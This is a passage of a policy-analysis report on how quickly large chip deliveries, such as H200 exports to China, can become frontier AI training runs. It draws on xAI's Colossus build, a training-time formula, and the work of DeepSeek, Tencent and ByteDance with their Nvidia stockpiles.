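# How fast a sudden inflow of AI chips can become a frontier training run

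## What must happen between a chip's arrival and a trained frontier model

Training a frontier AI model, meaning one about as capable as the best in existence, takes thousands of specialized processors working together for weeks or months. These processors, called accelerators or AI chips, have been scarce in China since the United States began restricting their export in 2022. But the restrictions change, and when they loosen, a large number of chips can reach buyers within a few months. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the US rules of January 2026 would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million of Nvidia's H200 accelerators, more than twice the number of comparable chips that forecasters expected Chinese factories to make that year.

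When a country short of AI chips suddenly receives hundreds of thousands of them, the time from delivery to a finished frontier model is the absorption time. If it is a few weeks, a change in export policy affects AI capabilities almost at once, but if it is two years, rivals and governments have that long to notice and respond. The buyer also has a reason to hurry, because chips become outdated. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025) estimates that recent generations stayed in use for frontier training for about four years, and Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year. A year of permits and construction can therefore use up a quarter or more of a chip's time at the frontier.

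### US chip controls on China, 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department announced the first broad export controls on October 7, 2022, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). They covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading chips for training. One criterion was the speed of a chip's interconnect, the links through which chips exchange data. Nvidia responded with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, with links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

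The Bureau (BIS) closed that route on October 17, 2023, by dropping the interconnect test. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, it believed the modified chips were nearly as good for training. Whether a chip needed a license now depended on its total performance, its performance per unit of area, and whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centers. The A800 and H800 now needed licenses. In November, Nvidia responded with the H20, a cut-down H100 with much slower arithmetic but fast memory, which made it better suited to running finished models than to training new ones.

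The Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025 and allowed shipments again in July (Semafor's *Debatable*, 2025). Nvidia then said that the government had assured it of licenses and that it hoped to deliver soon (Fortune, 2025). In August, BIS approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. By then Chinese officials were voicing security concerns about the chip, and Chinese regulators later banned its import, according to Khan and colleagues.

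In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in exchange for a 25% payment to the US government. The H200 has the arithmetic speed of the H100, more and faster memory, and almost six times the processing power of the H20. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the chips travel from Taiwan to the United States for a security review, and the government collects the 25% as an import tariff. The matching license rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on January 15, 2026. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review and capped a product's shipments to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

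A further rule, in force since November 19, 2026, covers chips that never enter China. Exporters need a license for chips that they know will go into a data center anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. In the same week, Nvidia disclosed that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

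Controls of this kind encourage buying in bursts. The Congressional Research Service points out that BIS takes time to write a rule and may give buyers warning, so Chinese firms can stockpile before the rule takes effect.

### Training in outline

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a piece of text. The first stage of training, pre-training, runs the model on trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The training program compares each prediction with the token that follows and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers prepare the base model for use by fine-tuning it on worked examples or applying reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers or sequences of actions (rollouts), a grader scores them, and the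 program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

A single H100 at realistic efficiency would take about 880 years to complete a pre-training run of 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP), and a large model would not fit in its memory. Developers therefore divide the work across many chips in several ways at once. They give each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different portion of the data, then combine the groups' adjustments to the model after every step. Within each group, they split the model itself, giving each chip some of the layers or a slice of every layer.

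The chips have to exchange results at each step and wait for the slowest one, so a fast chip on a poor interconnect spends much of its time idle. According to Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Nvidia's own interconnect, NVLink, carries up to 900 gigabytes per second per chip, compared with 64 for the common PCIe 4.0 standard. In the H200 systems Nvidia now sells, NVLink joins only eight chips, and a slower network connects these groups into a cluster. Industry experts told Khan and colleagues that developers can arrange pre-training work to avoid most network limits, though some penalty may appear in clusters well above 100,000 chips.

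Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design. Parts of these models are split into many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. A model with a trillion parameters might use 50 billion for any one token, and these active parameters determine how much arithmetic training takes. The cluster still has to hold all trillion parameters in memory, and tokens have to travel between chips to reach their experts, so the design reduces arithmetic but puts more load on the interconnect.

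During a long run, the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the parameters and everything else it needs to resume. If a chip fails, engineers replace or bypass it and restart from the last checkpoint, and the cluster repeats the work done since then. Checkpoints also let a developer pause a run, continue it on a larger cluster, or start post-training on an unfinished base model.

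### The stages and their order

Eight stages separate an order for chips from a finished model.

| Stage | Work | What it must wait for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Permission and delivery | Export license, testing, import approval, freight | Decisions by two governments |
| 2. Building | Power supply, transformers, cooling | Land, equipment and a grid connection or generators |
| 3. Racks and cabling | Mounting servers; connecting power, cooling and network | Chips and a usable building |
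| 4. Testing | Finding faulty chips, cables and switches under load | Racks and cabling |
| 5. Software | Adapting the training code to the chip and the cluster | A few sample chips; the whole cluster for final tuning |
| 6. Trial experiments | Small runs to settle the model's design, data and settings | Working software and some chips, old or new |
| 7. Final run | Pre-training the base model | A tested cluster, a settled design and prepared data |
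| 8. Post-training | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | A base model, old or new |

Importing the chips requires Chinese as well as American permission. Tang and Tran describe reports that Beijing approves imports of foreign chips selectively, in some cases only for companies that also buy a minimum share of domestic ones. A US license therefore does not determine when chips will arrive. In November 2026, an estimated 600,000 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting onward shipment, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026).

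The building can be prepared before the chips arrive, since this requires only a decent guess about their number and type. Blablová and Rahman list a design power of 700 watts for the H100, so 100,000 such chips draw 70 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers, the network or the cooling. Finding that much power is the slowest job, so a company that starts looking only on the day of delivery will delay its training run.

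While the license application is still pending, a lab with some older Nvidia chips can also use them to write and debug its code, compare model designs at small scale and prepare its data. This works best if the new chips use the same software layer as the old ones. A lab that switches between Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN, in either direction, has to redo a good part of the work.

The steps in the middle of the table are harder to reorder. Servers must arrive before an operator can cable them, and the network needs its cables before it can be load-tested. The operator can still do both hall by hall and start using the first hall while electricians work in the next. The final run needs most of the cluster working properly, because a single bad link can hold up thousands of chips. A developer can start on part of the cluster and move to more chips at a checkpoint, but must then retune how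 the work is divided. Post-training of a new base model mostly comes after the final run, while post-training of an existing model can begin as soon as any of the new chips work.

The absorption time is thus the length of the longest chain of stages that must happen one after another, which can be much shorter than the sum of all eight stages. If a buyer already has an empty powered hall, tested code and a settled model design when the chips arrive, it only has to install and test the racks, do the final run and complete post-training. A buyer with none of these probably waits longest for the building.

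### How long the final run takes

The final run is the one stage whose length follows from a formula:

days = total FLOP / (chips × FLOP per second per chip × MFU × productive time × 86,400)

The last number is the count of seconds in a day. For the numerator there is a widely used approximation:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations (FLOP) that training performs per active parameter per token. Making a prediction takes 2, because the model uses each active parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. The approximation leaves out some of the arithmetic that relates tokens to one another, so it slightly underestimates the total when the training texts are very long.

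Two terms in the denominator are percentages that account for different losses. Model FLOP utilization, or MFU, is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into the model's own calculations while training is running. It never gets near 100%. Even on plain matrix multiplication, with no network involved, H100s reached only 70 to 75% of their theoretical maximum in tests that Blablová and Rahman cite, and in a real run the chips also wait for memory and for each other. Productive time is the share of elapsed time in which training advances, excluding failures, restarts and repeated work.

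Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.67 × 10^13, or about 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the developer has 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second each, close to the H100's 989 trillion in the 16-bit number format. Their combined theoretical peak is 10^19 FLOP per second. At 40% MFU and 90% productive time, they average 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or 3.1 × 10^23 per day, so the run takes about 32 days.

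The length of the run changes in proportion to each input. If MFU falls to 20%, the run takes 64 days. On 10,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, at about 752 trillion FLOP per second and the same two percentages, it takes 43 days. The H20, at about a sixth of the H200's speed, needs more than six months, which shows how effective the 2023 rule was against training in particular. An H200 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that can train in 8 bits without losing accuracy could finish in little more than 16 days if MFU doesn't fall.

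The example is modest by current standards. In January 2025 the US government issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced. The rule would have controlled the parameters of unreleased models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size would take the 10,000 chips most of a year, and finishing it in the same 32 days would take 100,000 chips.

The formula implies that an inflow of a million H200s could finish the 10^25 run in under eight hours, but no developer would use them that way. Training steps must run in sequence, and beyond some point adding more chips to each step barely speeds up training, so a lab with more chips usually trains a bigger model instead of finishing early. The lab partly chooses how long the run lasts, and hardware failures lengthen it further.

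The chips would not all belong to one lab, either. In mid-2025, Blablová and Rahman estimated that China's domestic supply of Ascend chips could in theory perform 10^28 FLOP in a year, a thousand times the compute in the example. They still thought this was probably not enough for a leading model, because dozens of developers shared the chips, much of the capacity went to serving users, and large Ascend clusters had a record of poor MFU. The formula should therefore use the number of chips in one working cluster, which can be a small part of the total that arrived.

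### Absorptive capacity

The formula assumes that the buyer already has that working cluster. How quickly a buyer can assemble one depends on its absorptive capacity, a term that Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal popularized in a 1990 article about firms. They defined it as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, so a company that does its own research also gets more out of other people's.

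For AI chips, absorptive capacity is the number of new chips that a company or country can use productively for training within a given time. The emphasis on prior knowledge fits the software, testing and experiment stages well. A lab that has trained on thousands of H800s already has code, tools for handling failures and experienced engineers. Nearly all of that is useful on H200s, but less of it is useful on Huawei's chips. The idea fits the building stage less well, because experience in training models can't make up for a missing grid connection.

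## xAI's Colossus: 19 days from first rack to training

In the spring of 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had billions of dollars, experienced engineers and a large allotment of Nvidia chips, but no finished building for them and very little grid power. By September its cluster of 100,000 H100s, Colossus, was running in Memphis, Tennessee. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the feat "superhuman", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk is doubling the world's largest AI GPU cluster*. The build is therefore a good guide to how quickly, at best, a large delivery of chips can start work. The most often quoted figure, 19 days, covers only a small part of the build.

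### The build, from May 2024 to February 2025

xAI leased an empty factory where Electrolux had made household appliances. New construction would have taken 18 to 24 months by the quotes xAI received, according to Buntz (2025), in *How xAI turned a factory shell into an AI ‘Colossus’*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and company filings, dates the first work on the site to April 24, 2024, in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. xAI starts its own count slightly later. On September 2, Musk wrote that the team had brought the cluster online that weekend, 122 days "from start to finish", as Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*, reported. That puts the start in the first days of May.

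The chips came late in those 122 days. Nvidia (2024), which built the system with xAI, says training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Musk said the cluster went live on July 22, according to Data Center Dynamics' *xAI’s Memphis Supercluster has gone live*. If training started that day, the first rack arrived around July 3, two months into work on the building.

Training also began on only part of the cluster. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that it had around 32,000 chips in July and expected the rest by the fourth quarter, according to Datatechvibe's *xAI’s Memphis Supercluster is Live, with up to 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs*. Epoch AI estimates that it had fewer, 25,000, on August 11 and the full 100,000 on September 2. Even then, industry experts doubted that xAI had the power or the networking skill to run so many chips at once. According to Semafor's *Elon Musk’s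 new Memphis data center hits an AI milestone*, xAI did so in late September, about 12 weeks after the first rack.

xAI built Colossus to train Grok 3, the third generation of its language model. In July, Musk hoped to release it by December. Pre-training ended in early January 2025, according to Teslarati, and used ten times as much computing as Grok 2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. xAI launched the model in mid-February.

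| Date | Days from first rack | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About May 3, 2024 | −61 | xAI's count of 122 days begins |
| About July 3 | 0 | First rack arrives |
| July 22 | 19 | Training begins on part of the cluster |
| September 2 | 61 | Musk announces 100,000 chips online |
| Late September | About 84 | The chips reportedly run together |
| Early January 2025 | About 185 | Pre-training of Grok 3 ends |
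| Mid-February 2025 | About 230 | xAI launches Grok 3 |

The absorption time was about seven and a half months from the first rack, or five and a half from the day all the chips were online. It is unclear whether the job that started in July was Grok 3's final run. If that run began only when the whole cluster worked, it lasted a little over three months. At the 40% MFU and 90% productive time assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in that time.

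xAI then doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips, which took another 92 days according to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*. The two building periods did not follow directly on each other. xAI's timeline has 276 days between groundbreaking and full scale in February 2025, which is 62 more than 122 and 92 together. On February 17, by Epoch AI's reckoning, Colossus had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, and xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 of them.

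Several news reports misleadingly compare the 19 days with Huang's remark that projects of this size can take up to four years, which would have to include planning and construction. The 122 days are a closer comparison, although they exclude whatever xAI arranged before May.

### From racks to a working cluster

Engineers call the work between a rack's arrival and a reliable training job "bring-up". Workers first have to move each rack into place, connect its power and coolant, and check it for leaks. According to the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood, a typical liquid-cooled rack in Colossus holds eight servers with eight H100s each, above a unit that circulates the coolant. At 64 chips to a rack, 100,000 chips fill about 1,560 racks.

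Next, technicians cable the network. Every H100 in Colossus has its own network card, and three layers of switches connect the cards. A message to a distant chip travels up through the layers and down again. Most of these links are optical fibers, because copper cables can carry signals this fast for only a few meters. A transceiver at each end of a fiber converts between electrical signals and light. A cable in the wrong port may still carry data, so technicians have to compare the connections with the plan.

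Technicians then test the links one at a time. A bad link may fail to connect, corrupt too many bits, or repeatedly drop out and come back (called flapping). The technicians clean or replace the cable or transceiver and test again.

In the burn-in that follows, operators run the chips at full load for hours or days, because weak parts tend to fail early. This also exposes servers that overheat or have the wrong firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the hardware. At Colossus, Buntz describes Musk debugging a firmware mismatch at 4:20 in the morning while the team unplugged network cables to find unstable connections.

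Servers that pass tests individually can still perform badly together, so operators next test collective communication, in which many chips exchange data at once. In an all-reduce, the chips add up their separate adjustments to the model and each receives the total. In an all-to-all, every chip sends different data to every other chip, which is how tokens reach their experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Both operations finish only when the slowest chip does.

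That dependence means one slow server holds up the others, but it also helps engineers find it. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz et al., 2026) describes the type of network that Colossus uses and two years of experience with it. When one server is slow, the healthy ones alternate between sending at full speed and waiting, while the slow one never fills its link. Engineers can therefore identify the slow server from switches that record traffic every few microseconds, even before they know what is wrong with it. During one bring-up, engineers traced occasional drops in performance to a background program that periodically used system resources. After they stopped it, the network was still below full speed, and they found a wrong setting in the communication software.

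In the last step, operators run real training code on a few hundred chips, then a few thousand, and finally the whole cluster. If the speed per chip falls sharply at some size, they look for the cause before adding more chips. Colossus has four halls of 25,000 chips each, according to Lockwood, so xAI could train in one hall while it was still cabling the others. This is probably how training could begin after 19 days.

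### Time-to-AI and faulty links

Khashab and colleagues, nearly all of them Nvidia employees, use the term Time-to-AI for the period from installing the chips to running a full-scale training job. This period ends later than Nvidia's 19-day figure, which runs only to the first training of any size. For Colossus, the nearest equivalent is the 12 weeks from early July to late September, or less if the count starts with the last rack. They write that conventional data centers grow to capacity over one to two years, and that the time available for AI clusters is more than ten times shorter. Their own example, Colossus at four months, is only three to six times shorter.

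According to the paper, the network is perhaps the hardest part to get running quickly, because it needs hundreds of thousands of fragile optical cables and a noticeable share of them malfunction. One cause is dust, which fills a hall that is still under construction. A speck on an optical connector can make a link repeatedly drop and reconnect, raise its error rate or keep it from connecting at all. Operators switch off these links to keep them from slowing everything else down, so a new cluster runs with part of its network disabled.

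The missing links reduce bandwidth unevenly. In a simple two-layer network, each lower switch serves a group of servers and has a link to every upper switch. Two lower switches can exchange data only through an upper switch that both can still reach. If a tenth of the links fail at random, a pair of lower switches can use about 81% of the upper switches on average (0.9 × 0.9), but some pairs can use far fewer than others. A collective operation has to wait for its slowest exchange, so the worst-connected pairs limit its speed.

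The paper measures this effect on 480 H100s in 60 servers. The engineers disconnected a growing share of the upward links from a single lower switch and ran all-to-all operations across the whole group. With conventional Ethernet, speed fell by more than the lost capacity could explain, especially when the loss was very uneven. Conventional Ethernet assigns each stream of data to a path by a fixed rule, so it can keep sending streams toward a path that is already full. Spectrum-X switches choose a path for each packet based on which queue is shortest and which links farther along are broken. With these switches, all-to-all speed stayed within 3 to 10% of the ideal for the remaining links.

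In a second test on the same number of chips, the engineers disabled 10% of the links between the switch layers and measured transfers between pairs of chips. The bandwidth of the slowest 1% fell by 11%, from 378 to 335 gigabits per second, nearly in proportion to the missing links.

Nvidia sells this network and configured the Ethernet it was compared with, so the gap may be smaller at a company that has tuned its own Ethernet well. But any brand of network can have dirty or broken links. If the network tolerates them, the buyer can start a large job before technicians have repaired every cable. Otherwise, the buyer has to repair more cables first or accept a lower MFU in the first weeks.

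### Power ahead of the grid

In July 2024, the Memphis site could draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, according to Lockwood. Its substation could handle up to 50, and xAI had asked the utility for 150. Epoch AI estimates that the 100,000 chips and the equipment around them needed 139 megawatts of IT power in September. The 8 megawatts could have run fewer than 6,000 of the chips, even if none of the power went to cooling.

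xAI covered the difference with gas-fired generators on trailers. The first arrived in June 2024, according to Cleanview, a firm that collects data on energy projects, so they were on site before the first rack. xAI also rented about a quarter of the country's mobile cooling capacity, by Buntz's account.

xAI supplemented the generators with Tesla Megapacks, batteries the size of shipping containers, because generators and grids handle sudden swings in power draw badly. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same moment and then pause together to exchange data, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls abruptly. The batteries charge during the pauses and discharge at the peaks.

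People in Memphis objected to the project's gas generators and its speed. Hetzner reports alarm at how hastily city officials had agreed to the project, which the local utility expected to use up to a million gallons of water a day. Lockwood notes that the area had exceeded national air-quality standards for three years in a row before xAI came. xAI received a permit for gas turbines in July 2025, a year after training began, and the Southern Environmental Law Center appealed the permit.

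For its second Memphis data center, xAI put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let portable ones run for up to a year without an air permit. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that by July 2026 state regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines there, more than twice as many as the company had acknowledged. Together they could generate about 1,775 megawatts, comparable to Mississippi's largest power plants. Neighbors described a constant drone that kept their children awake. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026 over what it called an unpermitted power plant. The US Justice Department then asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that a shutdown would threaten national security.

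So far the objections have not stopped the turbines. But the method depends on regulators letting a company generate power before it settles the permits, and on having enough turbines to rent. If many companies tried it at once, regulators could become less lenient and rental turbines could run short.

### Colossus 2

The second data center is a test of whether xAI could repeat its speed. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that xAI bought a large Memphis warehouse on March 7, 2025, and had installed enough cooling for about 200 megawatts by August 22. It estimates that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI needed 15 months to install the same amount. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists the site's first cluster, about 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, as operational on October 19.

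SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock market listing, gives a much shorter time for that first cluster, 91 days. More than seven months passed between the purchase and the October date, so the 91 days must start well after the purchase, perhaps when the first racks arrived. As with the headline number for the first Colossus, the 91 days exclude much of the preparation.

Musk's statements about size also need checking. In January 2026 he called Colossus 2 the world's first gigawatt training cluster, according to Teslarati. Epoch AI estimated its IT power that month at 239 megawatts. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which would put the upper end of that range at roughly 335 megawatts, about a third of a gigawatt.

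The site has since grown, and in August 2026 it held the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks it second in the world in November, at about 946 megawatts, behind a site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Epoch AI expects it to reach about 1,530 megawatts in early 2027. At the end of November 2026, Musk announced a connection to the regional high-voltage grid that would add almost another gigawatt (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid*). The connection came about 13 months after the first cluster started, so a company that had waited for it would have left that cluster's chips idle for more than a year.

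xAI is no longer a separate company. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it in 2026 and made it part of a division called SpaceXAI, which now owns the chips at both sites. Anthropic, one of its main competitors in AI models, has rented all of Colossus 1 since about June 2026. It shares Colossus 2 with SpaceXAI and the coding-software company Cursor. According to Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, SpaceX has 3.6 gigawatts of data centers under construction and may be the fastest builder in the world, Chinese companies included.

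### How far the case carries over

xAI started with a building. The SpaceX filing gives two years as a typical time to bring a new 100-megawatt data center online from an empty site. Reusing a factory and renting power saved most of that. A buyer of H200s with a suitable shell could do something similar, and one with a finished, powered hall would be ahead of xAI, which spent the two months before the first rack preparing the site.

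Nvidia also helped xAI build the cluster, supplied the switches as well as the chips, and had its own reputation at stake. Chinese buyers may not get comparable help on site, and a license to import chips doesn't provide switches, cables or people who have debugged a network of this size. This could add weeks to bring-up, though a company that already runs large clusters of Nvidia chips would need less help.

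xAI also had code that already worked on H100s, because it had trained Grok 2 on them (about 8,000 according to Buntz, 15,000 according to Hetzner). It only had to make that code run on the new cluster's much larger number of chips. A Chinese lab moving from H800s to H200s is in much the same position.

Money is probably the easiest of xAI's advantages for a large Chinese internet company to match, though the sums are large. Epoch AI estimates that the first 100,000 chips and their data center cost $5.3 billion. xAI had raised $6 billion in May 2024, and it took over some chips that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, Musk's car company. According to the SpaceX filing, capital spending on AI rose from $463 million in 2023 to $5.6 billion in 2024, and the AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025, more than most companies would accept losing to gain a few months.

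If chips flowed in after a long license dispute, they might arrive in larger batches than xAI's did, and the pace of installation would matter more. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus went from 25,000 working chips on August 11 to 100,000 on September 2, or about 3,400 a day. Some of the added racks were probably in place before August 11, so the true pace of installation was likely lower. Even at 3,400 a day, one such site would need almost ten months to bring a million H200s online, so buyers in a hurry would have to divide them among several sites, each with its own power and crew.

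## How fast Chinese labs turned Nvidia stockpiles into frontier models

xAI bought chips for a model it already had in mind. In China the order was often the reverse: companies bought Nvidia chips while US rules still allowed it and worked out later what to train on them. The time from purchase to model was longer as a result. DeepSeek released its V3 model 14 months after the United States closed off sales of the H800 chips behind it, although the training run itself took less than two months.

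### Buying before the rules changed

The export controls of October 2022 left a gap that lasted a year. Nvidia could offer the A800 almost at once because it only had to blow fuses on A100s to slow their links to other chips, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Former officials told CSIS that the Biden administration understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not change the rule until October 2023. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China during the gap exceeded $9 billion, including some chips with little use in AI.

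The largest known orders came late in this window. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $1 billion worth of A800s, about 100,000 chips, for delivery that year and another $4 billion worth of chips for 2024, according to Malay Mail (2023). Yicai's *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says* reports Nvidia's reply that such companies often order many months ahead. The October 2023 rule took effect before the 2024 deliveries, so much of the $4 billion order probably never arrived in its original form, and adding up the orders would overstate what the four companies had.

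In November 2023, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company had one of China's largest inventories of AI chips and had been the first to order H800s. He expected the stock to last for at least a couple more generations of Hunyuan, Tencent's language model (Bloomberg Law, *Tencent Stockpiled Nvidia AI Chips for ‘a Couple of Generations’*, 2023). On the same call, he said Tencent would have to use its chips more efficiently and look for Chinese ones (Fortune, 2023).

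Eighteen months later, in May 2025, Lau gave almost the same answer, saying Tencent had enough high-end chips for "a few more generations", according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s Tencent boasts of 'strong stockpile' of AI GPUs*. He said smaller training clusters could also give very good results. Tencent may have added to its stock in the meantime, since TechPowerUp's *Tencent President Discusses Significant Stockpiling of AI GPUs* (2025) mentions reports that large Chinese firms had spent $16 billion on H20s. Lau was reassuring investors both times, and Tencent could size a "generation" to fit the chips it had.

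### High-Flyer's A100 cluster

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng cofounded in 2015 and that uses machine learning in its trading. According to Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an article in a Chinese business publication, the fund's first computing cluster, Fire-Flyer 1, had 1,100 chips and cost about 200 million yuan. Fire-Flyer 2, two years later, had about 10,000 A100s and cost 1 billion yuan. Fortune (2025) reports that Liang began buying Nvidia chips by the thousand in 2021 and that business partners did not take his plan for a 10,000-chip cluster seriously. According to CSIS, only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had as many chips by mid-2022, a few months before the A100 ban.

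*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues at DeepSeek, 2024) describes the second cluster in detail. High-Flyer built it in 2021 for ordinary deep learning, where most models had fewer than a billion parameters, so it saved money on the connections between chips. The chips communicated over PCIe instead of NVLink, and the eight chips in each server shared one network card, while Nvidia's standard server had nine cards. This design cost about half as much as Nvidia's and delivered about 80% of its performance. The cluster drew between 3 and 4 megawatts, a small fraction of what Colossus needed.

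Nvidia's all-reduce program ran slowly over the cheaper connections, so the engineers wrote their own, which moved 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes per second between servers, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 for Nvidia's. That was enough until the team turned to large language models, whose training requires chips to exchange far more data. The engineers then added NVLink bridges, each joining two chips, which raised the speed to more than 10 gigabytes per second. But the bridges were fragile and accounted for about 43% of the chip errors logged in a year. In a test with a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, using 16 times as many chips (640 instead of 40) made training 12 times faster.

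The time between 2021 and DeepSeek's founding in 2023 does not count as absorption time, because High-Flyer had bought the chips for other work. But it gave the future lab several dozen developers with experience of a large cluster. When Waves reported in May 2023 that High-Flyer wanted to train large language models, the fund already had a working cluster and people who could run it. By 2024, the developers' software saved a checkpoint every five minutes and tested every server weekly for faults.

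### DeepSeek-V2, V3 and R1

DeepSeek-V2 followed in May 2024, a year after that article and seven months after the H800 ban. DeepSeek probably trained it on H800s too. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that V2 has 236 billion parameters, of which 21 billion are active for any one token. The model uses a mixture-of-experts design with many small experts. It also compresses the data it keeps about earlier tokens (a technique called multi-head latent attention), so long texts take up less memory. DeepSeek reused both ideas in V3, so it could scale up a design it had already tested.

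V3 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), or 3.7 days on the cluster. All of pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 54 days. Training the model to handle longer text took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and post-training took 5,000. The total of 2.788 million GPU-hours, at an assumed rent of $2 each, gives the widely quoted cost of $5.6 million. The report states that this figure excludes all earlier research and trial runs.

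These numbers fit the formula for run length. Multiplying six operations by 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives a similar figure, 2.9 × 10^24, from its own model of training costs. To finish in 54 days, each H800 had to average about 343 trillion FLOP per second. That is 35% of the H100's theoretical speed with 16-bit numbers, close to the 36% assumed in the earlier example (40% MFU times 90% productive time). But DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8 bits, where the theoretical speed is twice as high, so the chips ran at only about a sixth of their theoretical speed in that format.

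Reaching even this speed on H800s took a lot of engineering. In V3's design, tokens travel between servers to reach their experts, and without countermeasures the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets a chip calculate on one batch of data while it exchanges another. They also limited each token to four servers, because links within a server were about three times as fast as links between servers. To check that 8-bit arithmetic wouldn't harm the model, they trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each and found that the error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version.

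Thanks to this preparation, DeepSeek never had to roll V3's final training run back to an earlier checkpoint. V3's training data extends to July 2024, and DeepSeek released the model in December. If the run began no earlier than July, data preparation, pre-training, post-training and evaluation fit into about five months. CSIS judges V3 and its successor R1 broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024.

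R1, which DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025, is V3's base model with additional reinforcement learning to make it reason at length. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the lab first tried the method on a 30-billion-parameter model using A100s. It then used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train a preliminary version, R1-Zero, and for about 80 hours to train R1. Including the time spent creating training examples, this took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of V3's total. The A100s bought in 2021 were still useful for experiments in about their fourth year. A small part of the H800 stock was enough to turn an existing base model into a much stronger one within weeks.

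### ByteDance and training on more than 10,000 chips

DeepSeek avoided some difficulties by using only 2,048 chips. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes what went wrong when ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained on six times as many. By September 2023, ByteDance's largest cluster for language models had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's Ampere chips, the generation that includes the A100 and A800. The company was already building clusters with the newer Hopper chips, which include the H800.

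ByteDance's engineers started from Megatron-LM, Nvidia's freely available training program. On 12,288 chips, Megatron-LM trained a 175-billion-parameter model at 41.2% MFU, while ByteDance's modified version, MegaScale, reached 55.2%. The improvement was equivalent to adding about 4,000 chips. Much of it came from running communication and calculation at the same time, as DeepSeek later did, and some came from changes to the model itself.

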